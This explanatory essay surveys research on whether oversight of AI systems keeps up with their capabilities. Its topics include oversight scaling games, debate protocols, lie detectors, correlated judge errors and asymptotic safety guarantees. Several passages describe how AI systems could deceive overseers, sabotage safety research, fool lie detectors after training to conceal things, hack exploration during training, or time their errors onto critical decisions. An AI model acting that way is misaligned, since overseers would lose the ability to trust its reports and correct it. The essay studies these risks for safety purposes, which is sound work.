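In three of the four games the growth rates favour the overseer, but a 400-point gap is enough to make oversight fail most of the time in two of them. In debate, these estimates put a judge 400 points behind the debaters barely above the 50% accuracy of picking a side at random, so debate is not a real exception.

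The code game has the opposite pattern: overseers start ahead, but adversaries improve faster. Stronger models did better as adversaries only because more of their flaws worked. Overseers were no less likely to notice a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. That source of improvement runs out once nearly every attempt works, so the steep slope may not continue.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing without reaching a plateau.

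### What a plateau does to the crossing

A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the overseer and the adversary have the same general ability, g, and the overseer's skill is 200 + 0.5g while the adversary's is g. The adversary starts 200 points behind but improves twice as fast as g rises, so it overtakes the overseer once g passes 400. If the adversary's skill levels off at 300, it never overtakes the overseer.

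| General ability | Overseer's skill | Adversary's skill, no plateau | Oversight succeeds | Adversary's skill, plateau at 300 | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 76% | 0 | 76% |
| 200 | 300 | 200 | 64% | 200 | 64% |
| 300 | 350 | 300 | 57% | 300 | 57% |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 300 | 64% |
| 800 | 600 | 800 | 24% | 300 | 85% |

The two cases are identical up to g = 300, so no experiment on models in that range could tell them apart. A plateau is most likely where the task has a perfect strategy or a check that even a very capable system cannot fool. For example, a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it, though someone must still make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted.

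Overseers are usually weaker than the systems they oversee. If the overseer's general ability is always 200 points lower, its skill is 100 + 0.5g, and the adversary matches it at g = 200. With the plateau, the overseer catches up again at g = 400. Oversight still wins eventually, but it fails more than half the time between those points, and one failure might be irreversible. An overseer whose skill stays fixed at 250, like the human in the pessimistic argument, never catches up.

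### Overseeing in several smaller steps

One response to a large capability gap is to divide it into smaller steps. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller steps make oversight easier at each step, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

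The table applies their formula to a target system 1,000 points above the first trusted overseer, assuming both kinds of skill rise one for one with general ability. The rows differ in how many points of advantage the game gives an overseer over an adversary of equal general ability.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.32% | 0.28% | 0.08% | 0.004% |
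| 300 points | 1.7% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| 600 points | 9.1% | 41.0% | 62.1% | 57.9% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps only if the game favours overseers. Without that advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. With a 600-point advantage, dividing the gap into five steps raises the chance of success from 9 to 62 per cent, but ten steps do worse than five, even though each step succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. When the advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the gap.

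In debate, Mafia and the simulated escape, the best number of steps rises with the gap, because the overseer's skill grows faster and later steps are safer. In the code game, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps. One step is best for larger gaps, because the overseer no longer has its head start. The success rates at a 400-point gap are already for the best number of steps, so dividing the gap further would not improve them.

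Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but a flaw that slips through one step might make the next more likely to fail. The adversaries were ordinary models told to play a part, and a model that training had made deceptive might behave differently. Engels and colleagues present the work as a way to estimate the risk of losing control, which they also express as a half-life for repeated attempts at oversight. The method is more useful for that purpose than the numbers, which come from early-2025 models playing simple games.

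### Results with newer models

Later experiments support the view that AI can help overseers, but only under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the three most capable pairs, judges did significantly better with the critic than when the proposer argued alone, mainly because they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.

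The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A gap in ability can therefore help oversight if the stronger system acts as a critic, but someone still has to check its claims. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect on the judges.

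Human judges also benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar technologies. They recruited participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while hearing from only one side didn't help. However, 58 per cent is still close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate favour the truth under idealised assumptions, but real judges evidently do not meet those assumptions.

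The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

Debate can also supply the reward signal in training, which gives the stronger system a chance to learn what sways the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn of rebuttal partly made up for a weak judge. With that turn, the weak judge's performance declined during training about as fast as a standard judge's did without it. But the weak judge started lower, so at the same rate of decline it becomes unreliable sooner.

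Some forms of oversight improve as the overseen model grows. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector that reads a model's internal activity and sends suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during training. At the detector's most sensitive setting, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34 per cent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent in one with 405 billion.

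Undetected deception fell slowly with size, by about 29 per cent for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 1 per cent would take nearly eight more tenfold increases. The detector also kept false alarms low only on data similar to its training data. In one family of models, detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged 43 to 67 per cent of honest answers, compared with 2 per cent for a matched detector. Most developers could not afford to review that many false alarms.

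*Did you lie?* (2026) found a similar trend across 31 models, in which lie detectors worked better on more capable ones. But on models that researchers had trained to conceal something, the accuracy of two of the detectors fell from 85 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. A trend measured on models that lie when asked to may therefore not apply to models that have learned to deceive.

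Overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and answers. *Did you lie?* warns that it may get harder if more capable models gain better control over what they write.

### The floor under many checks

Another optimistic argument doesn't depend on any single overseer being good. If each of many checks is right more often than not, adding checks should eventually drive the error to zero. The mathematician Condorcet proved a version of this for juries in 1785, assuming that jurors vote independently.

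*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10 per cent of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

Real checks fall between these extremes. Suppose that n judges estimate the same quantity, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The covariance of any two errors is then ρσ². The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

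nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore its variance by n², which gives

variance of the average = σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

As n grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and ρσ² remains. If ρ is 0.25, no number of judges can reduce the variance below a quarter of a single judge's. By the same formula, the panel is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

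| Correlation between errors | 9 judges | 32 judges | 1,000 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 24 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.55 | 2.56 |

The last row uses a measured value from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine AI models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the questions.

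Studies of larger panels also found this floor. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two votes by this measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth 3.5, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Carro and colleagues found no significant accuracy gain when they enlarged their panels of AI judges from three to seven.

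These figures come mostly from short tasks, some ambiguous enough that people disagree too. Human annotators also make correlated errors, though fewer, and by the same measure they have 4 to 5.8 effective votes in Kohli's data. Correlations may be higher or lower when judges assess whether a long piece of research is sound. The formula also overstates the benefit of averaging, because it covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge is too lenient by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that bias.

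Lowering ρ therefore helps more than raising n once a panel has a handful of members. With nine judges, cutting the correlation from 0.391 to 0.1 more than doubles the number of independent judges the panel is equivalent to. Adding similar judges could not do that, however many were added. Li and colleagues made smaller panels noticeably more diverse, and slightly more accurate, by exchanging at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate individually, but their answers largely duplicated one another.

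### When AI systems do the safety research

Some developers plan to let AI systems do much of the research on keeping their successors safe, which would greatly increase the hours of work that go into oversight. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this extra work might provide little independent evidence. They argue that even if the AI systems sabotage nothing, their research could contain systematic errors that nobody notices. They also argue that these errors could be more strongly correlated than those in human research, because the systems share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields of research share assumptions.

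Their example is a set of ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose someone starts with even odds and each paper halves the odds of scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and would be worthless as evidence if it were false. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that it is false, the probability of scheming is about 5 per cent, and more papers based on the same assumption cannot bring it below that.

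Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward AI systems that do research for work that human reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. The checking itself then causes the AI systems' errors to correlate with the reviewers' errors. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but here the test that exposes them might be the release of a dangerous system.

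Correlations are also hard to measure in advance. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, suppose two checks each fail independently half the time, and a third fails exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of these checks are independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. Testing the checks only in pairs would not reveal this dependence.

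One way to reduce this danger is to prioritise safeguards that fail in different circumstances, even if they are less reliable on their own. Dung and Mai recommend this after comparing seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluding that many share the same weaknesses. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the first, reduces that chance to 3 per cent.

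## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Experiments on today's AI systems cannot show how well oversight will work on much stronger ones, so some researchers look for proofs instead. Most of their proofs are asymptotic guarantees, which show that a method behaves well in the limit of enough training, data or time.

Many guarantees that hold only in the limit rest on convergence. A method's error converges to zero if, for every tolerance, there is some number of steps after which the error stays within it. The definition requires only that this number exists, as with the two constants in big-O notation. Errors that shrink like 1/n and 1/ln n both converge to zero, but the first falls below 1 per cent after 100 steps and the second after about 3 × 10⁴³. Convergence also puts no limit on early errors. A method still converges if it answers its first trillion questions wrongly, more than a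 person could watch in a lifetime, and all later ones correctly.

### Reichenbach and the long run

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used convergence to justify learning from experience in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 tosses of a coin land heads. His rule is to assume that the long-run share is 60 per cent and to correct this figure as more tosses come in. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can prove the share will settle down. But if it has a limit, the rule eventually gets as close to it as anyone likes, and if it has none, no method could find one. He concluded that people have nothing to lose by following the rule.

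Critics replied that any finite record is compatible with any limit. If only 30 per cent of the next million tosses land heads, the first thousand barely affect the overall share, which becomes 30.03 per cent. Reichenbach's rule is also not the only one that converges. Another rule might predict 90 per cent heads for the first trillion tosses, regardless of the results, and then switch to the observed share, and it would have the same guarantee. Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, spent years looking for a reason to exclude such rules. Reichenbach had preferred his own because it was simpler, but simplicity does not make a rule more accurate by any given date.

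Reichenbach knew that a series might converge too late to be useful, and he used the term "practical limits" for series that converge within the range of human observation. Assuming that a series has a practical limit amounts to assuming the fourth premise of an "eventually" argument, that the crossing falls within the period that matters. Statisticians get a bound for a finite number of coin tosses by assuming that the tosses are independent and the coin never changes. Under those assumptions, the share of heads after 1,000 tosses will be within about 3 percentage points of the true chance 95 per cent of the time.

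### Solomonoff's constant and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and weights each k-bit program by 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler explanations count more. No real computer could run it, but it guarantees much more than convergence.

Suppose the shortest program that produces a sequence of 0s and 1s has K bits. Whenever the method predicts the next digit wrongly, that digit rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The shortest program is never ruled out and keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the total weight can halve at most K times. The method therefore makes at most K errors, however long the sequence is.

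K depends on the choice of universal machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, which reflects the length of a program that translates between the two machines. If the translator is a million bits long, a bound of 100 errors becomes 1,000,100, which is useless to someone who will make only 10,000 predictions.

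The choice of machine can matter much more for an agent that acts as well as predicts. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, weights possible worlds in the same way and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that puts most of the weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent therefore never deviates, and so never finds evidence against this world.

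For example, suppose that world has 91 per cent of the weight and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating is worth at most 0.09, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. In a prediction task, AIXI could keep to a policy that gets a third of the digits right, even though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

The constant that causes this failure can be small. Programs written for an ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on a bad machine that makes AIXI stick to any given policy worth more than 0.001. A predictor that used the bad machine would make at most about ten more errors, because it sees the right answer after each mistake. AIXI might never recover, because it learns nothing about the rewards of actions it does not take.

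Leike and Hutter regarded such machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a choice of weights that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

A guarantee can also be true but not help us choose between policies. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one there is a world where it earns the maximum reward and the others earn nothing.

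### Agents that must try everything

AIXI can get stuck because it explores too little. An asymptotically optimal agent explores enough that, in every computable world, the gap between its expected reward and the best reward still available to it shrinks to zero. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, assuming only that the true world does not offer near-perfect rewards forever.

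Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 50 attempts. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to keep trying. It also has to keep trying every other course of action, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one eventually will. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation.

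A destroyed agent still satisfies the guarantee. If it can no longer earn any reward, the best available reward and the reward it receives are both zero, so there is no gap between them. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

The theorem about destruction is also an "eventually" argument. It gives no date, and the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore less often as they learn, so one might do useful work for centuries before it is destroyed. But the theorem shows that asymptotic optimality is not a standard of safety.

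An agent can do better by giving up the guarantee. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untested one might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another test is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops testing.

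Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. They prove that in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and the agent is safe only if the mentor avoids disastrous experiments.

### Logical induction

Some convergence theorems lack a useful rate because nobody has found one. For logical induction, a general rate that anyone could compute is impossible.

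*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises it each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits at these prices. The price of any provable statement must therefore approach $1, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying it. But the definition allows a trader to make a trillion dollars first, as long as the profits eventually stop.

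*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that no program can compute, for every provable statement, how long its price takes to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could. Given any statement and any price below $1, it would name a day after which the statement, if provable, would stay above that price. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a provable statement. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement does not approach $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in general, so the supposed program cannot exist.

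A useful bound therefore has to cover a narrower class of problems. Learning about particular kinds of statement could still be fast.

### The debate safety case

The most detailed attempt to use such a guarantee for AI safety is based on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. Developers train it through debates between two AI systems, judged by a human or a model that imitates human judgement.

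Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee" because it infers honesty from very good performance in training. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, where the work originated, defines such guarantees more broadly. They are proofs that a process with enough resources, such as training time and good human data, will meet a stated specification. The safety case has four main claims:

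1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training reaches such an equilibrium in a realistic time. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can quickly solve simpler games of this kind, but they warn that debate may have "bad constants or exponents". For example, a model that has learned a rule of thumb from many examples may need an enormous tree of arguments to defend it step by step.

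Training could also converge on the wrong behavior because of exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids strategies that would earn high rewards so that training does not reinforce them. The safety case therefore needs "exploration guarantees", or evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. No one yet knows how to obtain these. One proposed test is to freeze the debater that defends answers and train its opponent further. If the defender's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

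Debaters may fail to learn even when they hold nothing back. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that must infer from the judge's verdicts what the judge accepts as proof. On some problems, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A winning honest strategy can therefore exist that debaters cannot learn through training.

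The claim about errors at equilibrium depends on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure in which a judge assesses every possible branch of arguments and counterarguments. A real debate follows only one branch, but good debaters should reach the same verdict. Random mistakes by the judges average out over training, but systematic ones do not.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, without knowing which ones. The debater attacking an answer may then overrule the judge on that share, so an answer wins only if its supporting argument would survive any such set of mistakes. But the share depends on which questions are counted. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of everyday questions, trained debaters might still steer most of their debates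 into that 1 per cent. The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the share on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could check some judgements. Failing that, developers could assume the largest share of errors that leaves the method useful, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing".

Lechner and colleagues found that rare misjudgements can do far more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k false ones, a good algorithm's error rate approaches the rate of false answers. In debate, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but at least a constant times d × k if the judge is wrong k times. If that constant is 1, d is 20 and the judge errs in 1 per cent of debates, the system is wrong on 20 per cent of questions,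 and more training does not help. These problems are specially constructed, so the result does not show that judging errors usually multiply in this way.

### When an error rate is tolerable

Developers would keep debating every answer and retraining the system at short intervals to stop the error rate from drifting during use. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the stakes.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as the system can cause. They call a use low-stakes if a small number of bad decisions can do only a little damage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before each reset and errs on 0.1 per cent of them. Those ten or so errors are tolerable if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five.

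In high-stakes use, one bad action may be enough to cause serious harm, so a guarantee about the average error rate gives little protection. Suppose a system is guaranteed to err on at most 0.1 per cent of decisions, and 100 of its next million decisions are critical. If its errors are random, the expected number of critical errors is at most 0.1. A system that could choose when to err might get all 100 critical decisions wrong and everything else right, with an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. As UK AISI points out, learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, but an advanced system might control them strategically. Retraining would come too late, because the harm happens before the next update.

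A constant error rate also adds up in low-stakes use. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions is at most a constant times ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions between updates. An error rate of ε′ at equilibrium adds at most a constant times ρε′T. If both constants are 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.001, the second bound exceeds the first after 100 million decisions. From then on, more retraining can do little to reduce the average loss.

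### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can sometimes split an easy question into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest opponent can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten, and the opponent must guess again. After 20 rounds, the opponent will have guessed correctly every time in only one debate in 10²⁰.

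An honest debater with unlimited computing power would always find the factor, so a theorem about unlimited debaters still holds. But training depends on the results of actual debates, and the dishonest debater wins nearly all of these, so more training would reinforce dishonesty. The problem also appeared in experiments with human debaters in 2020, before theorists had a way around it.

### Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

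In 2018 Irving and two co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power, listening to debaters with unlimited computing power, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size, which is 20 times a constant for a problem of a million bits. In theory, the main obstacle is therefore the debaters' effort rather than the judge's.

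Doubly-efficient debate, from 2024, limits the debaters' computation as well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. One debater states the probability of each step of a computation in turn, the other may challenge any of these claims, and the judge settles the challenged claim. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, whereas in recursive debate they need to explore only a small part of it.

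Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage. A prover splits the question into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability rather than finding the false one. The prover gains only by showing that a particular probability is too high or too low. In the example with primes, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover cannot locate the factor either, so it cannot reliably do better.

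Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover while using not much more computing power than the prover. But an honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance x of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρx of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics must overturn at least a quarter of the positive studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

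A long mathematical proof is unstable because one false step ruins it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof checkers.

Their theorem includes a formula for the cost, so we can estimate when debate becomes cheaper than checking the whole argument. If the argument has d levels with q subclaims at each split, checking all of it takes about qᵈ steps. The bound on the cost of one debate is a constant times

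q × 2³ᑫ × n × d³ / η²

Here n is the length of the question, and η is the margin of error in the rewards. For answers to be right 95 per cent of the time, η must be a hundredth of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Suppose q is 10 and ρ is 2, which is about right for a majority vote among ten true subclaims. Even if n and the hidden constant are both 1, the bound falls below the work needed for a full check only when the argument has about 10⁵⁰ steps. Splitting into fewer subclaims reduces the factor 2³ᑫ, but each level then saves less work.

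This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might do much better. But UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that the existence proof for a suitable estimator relies on an exponential-time algorithm, so it does not show that training would find one. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also report an error in an earlier proof of the theorem and fix it by changing the definition of stability.

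### The case for asymptotic theorems

Buhl and colleagues concede that their safety case is not strong with current techniques. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, acknowledges that no asymptotic guarantee exists for neural networks and does not aim to prove one. It plans to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

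One reason to do this is to rule out hopeless methods. If dishonesty wins a training game however long training lasts, developers need a different game. Resolution expects such filters to matter more as AI systems produce research ideas faster than people can test them, and its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But a filter based only on the limit can reject useful methods, because a method that eventually fails may still work for as long as anyone needs it. The objection to simple recursive debate is convincing because the failure occurs at realistic sizes, with numbers a few hundred digits long.

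Theorems also show which assumptions an argument depends on, so experimenters can test them. The debate safety case replaces the vague question of whether a system is scheming with the narrower one of whether it is passing up reward. Researchers can test stability by making small changes to subclaims and seeing how often the verdict changes. They can also test debate as a whole, and Elasky and colleagues found that it can help a weak judge reward a stronger model.

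Finally, extra assumptions can sometimes turn a limit into a finite bound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates must be supplied for each application. If they are 20 and 5 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 25 per cent of the time. If ten rounds are independent, the chance that it survives them all is less than one in a million. Mistakes that recur from round to round set a lower limit on that chance, as they do for panels of judges.

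## Whether defence eventually beats attack

Recurring mistakes limit what repeated checking can achieve, but software flaws can be repaired for good. The "eventually" argument is that defenders will win because software has only a finite number of flaws to repair. The standard model of this argument supports its conclusion, but growing effort on both sides helps attackers first.

### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

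The offence–defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Writers on war have often expressed it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that a single ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. But the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because attackers can go round it, but doubling the spending closes the gap.

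They describe a conflict with a contest success function, F, which gives the attacker's expected success, S, when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D:

E[S] = F(A, D)

If both sides increase their investment in the same proportion, the attacker's success may go up or down. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied two very different conflicts in which it rises and then falls as investment grows, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

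One of the conflicts is a land invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 10,000 soldiers from each side, and the attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they meet. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. The attackers fill as few crossings as they can.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each crossing | Crossings attacked | Attackers who break through |
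|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attackers gain at first because they can break through in more places, but eventually there are enough defenders to hold every crossing. The share of the attacking army that breaks through falls from the start, from 80 per cent to 60, 40, 20 and then zero, so the attackers' early gain appears only in the total number who break through. The total usually matters more, since it determines what the attackers can do once inside.

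### A program with 1,000 flaws

The other conflict is a search for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The attackers find 1,000p flaws, and the defenders miss a fraction 1 − p of those, so the attackers hold 1,000p(1 − p) zero-days. That is about 10 if p is 0.01, 250 if p is 0.5, and about 10 again if p is 0.99.

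When p is 0.01, attackers have also found only one in a hundred of the flaws that defenders find. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching therefore hardly reduces the attackers' supply of flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds when both sides search little, but not when they search a lot.

The model gives no dates, but it does show how long the attackers' supply grows relative to how long it shrinks. If each unit of effort finds a fixed share of the remaining flaws, effort has to grow 69-fold to raise p from 1 to 50 per cent, and another 6.6-fold to raise it to 99 per cent. If both sides double their effort every year, the attackers' supply grows for about six years and then falls back to its starting level in less than three.

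Attackers can succeed with only a few zero-days. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used four. To leave attackers with less than one on average, p has to exceed 99.9 per cent.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in any conflict that meets four conditions. Fully protecting a point must stop attacks there, and defenders must be able to protect every point fully if they invest enough. When they invest less, attackers must be able to find gaps. Finally, attackers must achieve some success overall if they succeed at any point, and fail overall if they fail at every point.

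Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average, 0.4 out of 10 missiles get through, 4 out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000. More investment on both sides always helps the attacker here, because a ship's interceptors get in one another's way if it fires too many at once. Defensive drones might meet the condition, since they can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that far from certain.

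### The argument in 2026

The 2026 version of the argument is that AI will eventually favour defence by finding almost all zero-days, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. Human experts could examine only a tiny part of the world's code, so p was small. Fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, automated some of the work, but skilled people needed a long time to set it up. AI models can read most code with little preparation. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software, much of which nobody had searched before.

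Optimists estimate that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. The estimate depends on severe flaws usually being easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. This is less true of timing errors and errors in cryptographic protocols.

The transition is difficult because publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update, and AI makes this faster too.

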